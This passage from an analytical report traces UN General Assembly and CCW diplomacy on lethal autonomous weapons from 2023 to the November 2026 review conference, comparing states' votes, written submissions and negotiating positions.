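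Some states argued that existing law is enough. Russia said that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no updating, and it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. Israel called the same law "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use. Turkey condemned the weapons more strongly than Russia or Israel did. It regards those outside meaningful human control as contrary to humanitarian law, and it concluded that the law therefore already deals with the problem.

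Russia's delegate also said that autonomous weapons can be more efficient than human operators and less likely to make mistakes. The best answer to this is in Egypt's explanation of vote, although the delegate did not mention Russia. It said that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it "can never determine what is ethical". Trials could in principle confirm or refute Russia's claim about error rates, but Egypt's objection would apply even to a machine that never made an error, because the objection concerns who decides to kill.

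The other reply, which António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric made in their joint call, is that states interpret the general rules differently. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were not pressing for a treaty, but they in effect conceded the point in March 2023 when they submitted draft articles to the expert group to clarify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

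India, Iran and Turkey pointed out that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and Turkey warned that a binding text without one "might be open to abuse". China and Israel complained more narrowly that the sponsors had blurred the difference between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". Without the word "lethal", a treaty could also cover machines that damage equipment or injure people without killing them. Israel feared that such a broad debate would slow progress.

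States need a definition before they can sign a treaty, but they may not need one before they start negotiating, since settling the scope of the rules is a large part of what negotiators do. Insisting on a definition first can postpone negotiations in the CCW indefinitely, as China's conditions can. Turkey observed that years of debate in Geneva had produced no definition, and took this as a reason to go step by step, starting with a code of conduct. A supporter of a treaty could equally take it as a reason to negotiate outside the CCW.

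Some states argued that new rules would be premature. Australia and the United States said in nearly identical words that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and that states must first clarify how existing law applies. About four weeks after Guterres and Spoljaric proposed a 2026 deadline, South Korea said it thought "an arbitrary deadline" would not help. Israel argued that expectations of the technology would keep shifting and advised a "prudent and measured" approach.

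According to Brazil's delegate, governments that expect innovation to outpace diplomacy want to go straight to a treaty, while those with "ambitions to develop those capabilities" would rather see what the systems can do before accepting restrictions. Egypt was harsher, blaming the lack of progress on a "misguided belief" among some states that they could keep an absolute lead. Neither delegate disputed that the technology was still changing, but both argued that waiting suits the countries that are ahead.

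### India, a Non-Aligned member that voted no

India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose CCW parties have asked for binding rules since 2018. But in 2023 India voted against a resolution that stopped short of calling for negotiations.

In the votes on individual paragraphs, India supported the third paragraph of the preamble, on the "serious challenges and concerns" that military uses of the technology raise. It cast the only vote against the next paragraph, on the effects of autonomous weapons on "regional and international stability". It also opposed the paragraph on human rights and abstained on all four operative paragraphs. In its explanation, India said states had no agreement, "let alone consensus", on the concept of regional stability. It also wanted to keep the emphasis on the word "lethal" and said parallel mandates duplicate effort and resources.

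India's delegate said nothing against a treaty as such, and asked for more work in the CCW on definitions, with a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". It would therefore be wrong to cite the vote as proof that India rejects a treaty, or to count India as a supporter because of the Movement's statements. India's own explanation is better evidence of its position, and indicates that the government is in no hurry for a treaty.

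Other members of the Movement besides India also withheld support in 2023. Belarus, Mali and Niger voted no, and five of the eight states that abstained are members (Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates). Most of the Movement voted yes, but most of the states that withheld support belong to it, even though it speaks in favour of new law. Turkey was the only NATO member that withheld support.

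The sponsors seem to have taken some account of the objections. By 2025 they had replaced "regional and international stability" with "international peace and security", a phrase from the UN Charter that is harder to oppose. Three states voted against the 2024 text, so at least two of the five that voted against the 2023 text did not do so again.

### Military AI and the states that resist

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series of resolutions on artificial intelligence in the military domain, which began with resolution 79/239 in 2024. This series covers much more than autonomous weapons. For example, a program that sorts satellite images for analysts or plans supply routes is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, because it does not attack anything. The series also has a more modest aim. In the 2025 successor, the sponsors proposed three days of informal exchanges in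 Geneva in 2026, and the Dutch delegate said that these exchanges presumed no fixed endpoint, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

On 6 November 2025 the committee approved the military AI text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The text on autonomous weapons received ten fewer votes in favour the same day. The plenary adopted the AI text by 167 to 5. According to the United Nations press summary, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, India and Turkey, which had withheld support from the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, are on neither list, so each either voted yes or did not vote.

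A resolution on a broad topic can still fail to win broad support if it makes an explicit demand, which states accept less readily than a call for talks. The committee's text demanding human control over nuclear weapons command systems, including those that use AI, passed by only 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. In 2025 it complained that the sponsors of the AI text were promoting an exclusively Western idea of "responsible" use, and repeated its 2023 argument that the technology can reduce errors. It also dismissed the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons as a repetition of known positions by a limited number of states. Stop Killer Robots put attendance at 96 states, about half the UN's membership. Iran, which abstained, thought it premature to claim that humanitarian law applies fully to military AI. This contradicts Russia's case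 against a treaty on autonomous weapons, which depends on that law applying fully to them.

Israel abstained in 2023 on the autonomous weapons resolution as a whole and on every paragraph in the table above. Two years later, it voted against the AI text. This may suggest a harder line, but the comparison is limited because the two texts covered different subjects.

The United States reversed its position on military AI in 2025. In 2023 it voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and for each of the listed paragraphs, and said it was "pleased to support" the text, while opposing any parallel process. In October 2024 it was one of the original sponsors of the first military AI draft, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). A year later it voted against the successor. The main addition to the text was three days of talks, which hardly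 explains the reversal. The change of administration in January 2025 is the more likely cause.

That vote does not show how Washington voted on autonomous weapons in 2025. Each text drew five votes against in committee, but not necessarily from the same five states. Belarus, for example, voted against the autonomous weapons text in 2023 but only abstained on military AI. The UN General Assembly's voting list records the two texts separately, and anyone citing a state's vote should use the entry for the relevant text.

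By November 2026, a month after the 163 votes in New York, the United States openly opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The broadcaster CNA reported that resistance from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States, had weakened the agreement at the CCW's review conference and left undecided whether future measures would be legally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent.

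## What states wrote and did when asked for specific rules

In 2024 the United Nations asked governments to state in writing what they wanted done about autonomous weapons. Two years later, in Geneva, they had to agree on wording. Both tasks required more precision than a First Committee speech or vote.

### Who replied to the Secretary-General

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office invited every member and observer state to send its views, as the Assembly had requested in its 2023 resolution. The office asked about humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, and about the role of humans in the use of force. It printed the replies that arrived by 25 May in an annex to the Secretary-General's report and posted later ones on its website.

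The contents page of the United Nations report lists individual replies from 42 member states and Palestine. Another 17 members took part through two joint texts, one from an Ibero-American summit and the other from countries promoting a draft CCW protocol. Other totals are higher. Klare and Liang's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024) counts 73 states, probably because it includes some that had only endorsed a joint document. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 49 individual states, including Brazil, whose own reply is not in the annex.

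Of the 193 members, 151 sent no individual reply in time. Thirteen states had opposed the draft resolution or abstained in the First Committee's 2023 vote, and only four of them replied (China, India, Israel and Russia). Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were among the nine that did not. Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone were the only African governments to reply individually. The annex is good evidence of what interested governments want, but not of what the membership as a whole wants.

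### What the replies contain

In the report's summary, UN officials attributed most positions to "many" or "several" states, or wrote only that "the view was expressed". One of these anonymous views, that humanitarian concerns alone are not enough to justify restricting a weapon, closely matches a passage in Russia's submission. Readers have to consult the annex to find out which states hold a view, or how many do.

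States noted that they had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Several thought negotiators could settle one while drafting the prohibitions, or could begin without an exact one. Several wanted to exclude certain air and missile defence systems because these are defensive and their software follows fixed rules rather than probabilities. Several also warned about "nominal human input", arguing that a weapon should still count as autonomous if an operator presses a button but has no real influence on which target the software attacks.

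Many states wanted to keep human control, and their replies described it more specifically than most speeches do. Taken together, the replies would require users to understand the weapon and its surroundings, limit its targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to interrupt it. But Australia argued that humanitarian law does not expressly require human control. The United States wrote that it does not use the term "meaningful human control" in its own policies, and that the real issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It added that weapons such as the Patriot air defence system have selected and engaged targets for decades without legal controversy.

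The United Kingdom endorsed "meaningful human control" but saw "no gap" in existing law, so a government's use of the phrase is weak evidence that it wants a treaty.

Many states supported the two-tier approach. Automated Decision Research found that 47 of 58 submissions from states and groups favoured some form of prohibition or regulation. Only 12 referred to a need to prohibit weapons that target people, one of the two bans the Red Cross has proposed.

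The submissions were more divided on legal form. By the same tally, 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, and 27 treated the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum. These figures count submissions rather than governments, so a state can be counted more than once. Costa Rica, for example, replied individually and joined both joint texts. The 58 submissions also include regional declarations.

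### Austria, China and Russia compared

Austria leads the supporters of a treaty and Russia is a major military power that resists one. China falls between them.

| | Austria | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention | States should agree on key characteristics before they negotiate rules | A fully autonomous uncrewed weapon, "other than ammunition", that works without any operator involvement |
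| Human control | "Meaningful human control", including limits on duration, area, targets and number of engagements | AI should always remain under human control | Necessary, but each state should choose its form |
| Prohibitions | Weapons whose effects users cannot explain, predict or control, and weapons that target people in ways that violate human dignity | "Unacceptable" weapons only | None beyond existing law |
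| Legal form | A binding instrument by 2026 | A legal instrument for "unacceptable" weapons | No new instrument |

Austria and Russia are closest on the methods of control. Russia also listed limits on targets, time, area and scale, and the ability to switch a weapon off. Austria would make such limits obligatory, whereas Russia would let each government decide.

Two details make the Russian position less restrictive than it first appears. Russia would allow either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene, which might mean one machine supervising another. Its definition of autonomous weapons also excludes ammunition, so a single-use attack drone would fall outside the definition if it counted as ammunition, however it selected its target.

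China was less confident than Russia in existing law. It saw "considerable uncertainty" over whether the law is adequate, for instance because autonomous weapons may be unable to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Automated Decision Research, which had warned that its summaries might contain translation errors, reports that China also wants a legal instrument on "acceptable" weapons. In the UN's translation, China asks only for "risk mitigation measures" for those weapons. The difference matters because nearly every weapon an army would want is "acceptable" under China's 2018 criteria.

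António Guterres gave his own conclusions at the end of the report. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them. He repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. He also called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral line", but did not list it as a separate prohibition.

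Guterres's "strong sense that time is running out" was not common among those who replied. Russia thought it premature even to discuss "rules of conduct". Guterres also suggested informal consultations, which the Assembly ordered that December.

### Two days in New York

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025 and were open to all UN members. In the resolution that ordered them, the UN General Assembly cited its "near universal membership" and the need for developing countries to take part effectively.

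Regional organisations, campaigners, academics and companies attended alongside the 96 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Geneva expert group, briefed the meeting and welcomed delegates who were new to the subject. The programme, kept in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), had separate sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, a broader range than the Geneva talks, which focus on humanitarian law.

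Many states called for a treaty at the informal consultations, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Because the consultations were informal, participants could not open negotiations, choose a forum for them or decide whether new rules should be binding. They also took no vote, so the "wide support" for a treaty in the title of Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) means support among the states that chose to attend and speak.

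*Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025) records a joint statement that Australia delivered for 21 states. Eighteen of them belong to NATO, and the United States was not among the 21. The statement is not evidence that they agree on a treaty, because they had taken different positions on one a year earlier. Bulgaria had asked the Secretary-General for a new CCW protocol, and Portugal had joined the Ibero-American call for a binding instrument, while Australia did not support negotiating one.

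### From 42 states to an agreed text

On 5 September 2025, the last day of an expert group session in Geneva, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to start negotiating in the CCW from the chair's "rolling text" (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). Brazil later submitted the statement as a working paper to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. The commitment was more specific than a general call for a treaty because it named a forum and a draft, but its key sentence did not mention legal form. Stop Killer Robots noted that the 42 included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

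The 18 December version of the expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gave a broad definition of a lethal autonomous weapon: a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Unlike China's criteria, it did not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or impossible to stop. The wording was provisional, because no part of it would count as agreed until states had agreed on everything.

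The number of states ready to negotiate grew over the following year. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 in August 2026, of which 66 were CCW parties. By September the total was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol, but by custom the conference would still decide by consensus.

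On 5 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report, which includes a set of elements for an instrument. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the agreement to 128 countries. Since the CCW has 128 parties, the figure probably means that no party objected, not that 128 governments spoke in favour. The text was not yet public that day.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the result "an important step" in a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament and favours a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had badly weakened the report. These judgements are compatible, because the group completed its mandated task but, according to UN Transcripts, did so "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. In den Bosch also chose not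 to recommend a next step, leaving that to the CCW's review conference in November.

A state can join a consensus while conceding little, as Turkey's reservation shows. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement created no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. The delegate also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

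### Competing proposals for the November conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's parties negotiate a new protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. New Zealand's 2025 speech to the First Committee had left open whether it would support a protocol.

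Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, released a slower version on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Britain, France and Germany proposed leaving the instrument's legal status open. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding text, according to The Science Diplomat (2026). Russia resisted any mandate to negotiate. The proposals differed in legal force and speed, so a delegation could support further work without supporting a treaty.

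### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

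On Friday night supporters of a treaty settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30.

On Saturday 21 November the parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with two years to draw it up, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The sequence of drafts is less certain than the outcome, because the parties bargained in private and Løvold relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

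The decision still allows a treaty, because the parties could adopt the finished instrument as a protocol. But that would take another consensus, which Russia or the United States could block. The parties also missed Guterres's 2026 deadline.

### Why 98 and 163 measure different things

Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a new count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline overstates the count, which includes states that were open to a binding protocol as well as those that supported one. Three weeks earlier in New York, 163 states had voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons.

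The New York vote was an official vote on a whole resolution, and it was open to states outside the CCW. The 98 is a campaign's reading of what governments said about one question, the legal force of new rules. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that 65 governments changed their minds.
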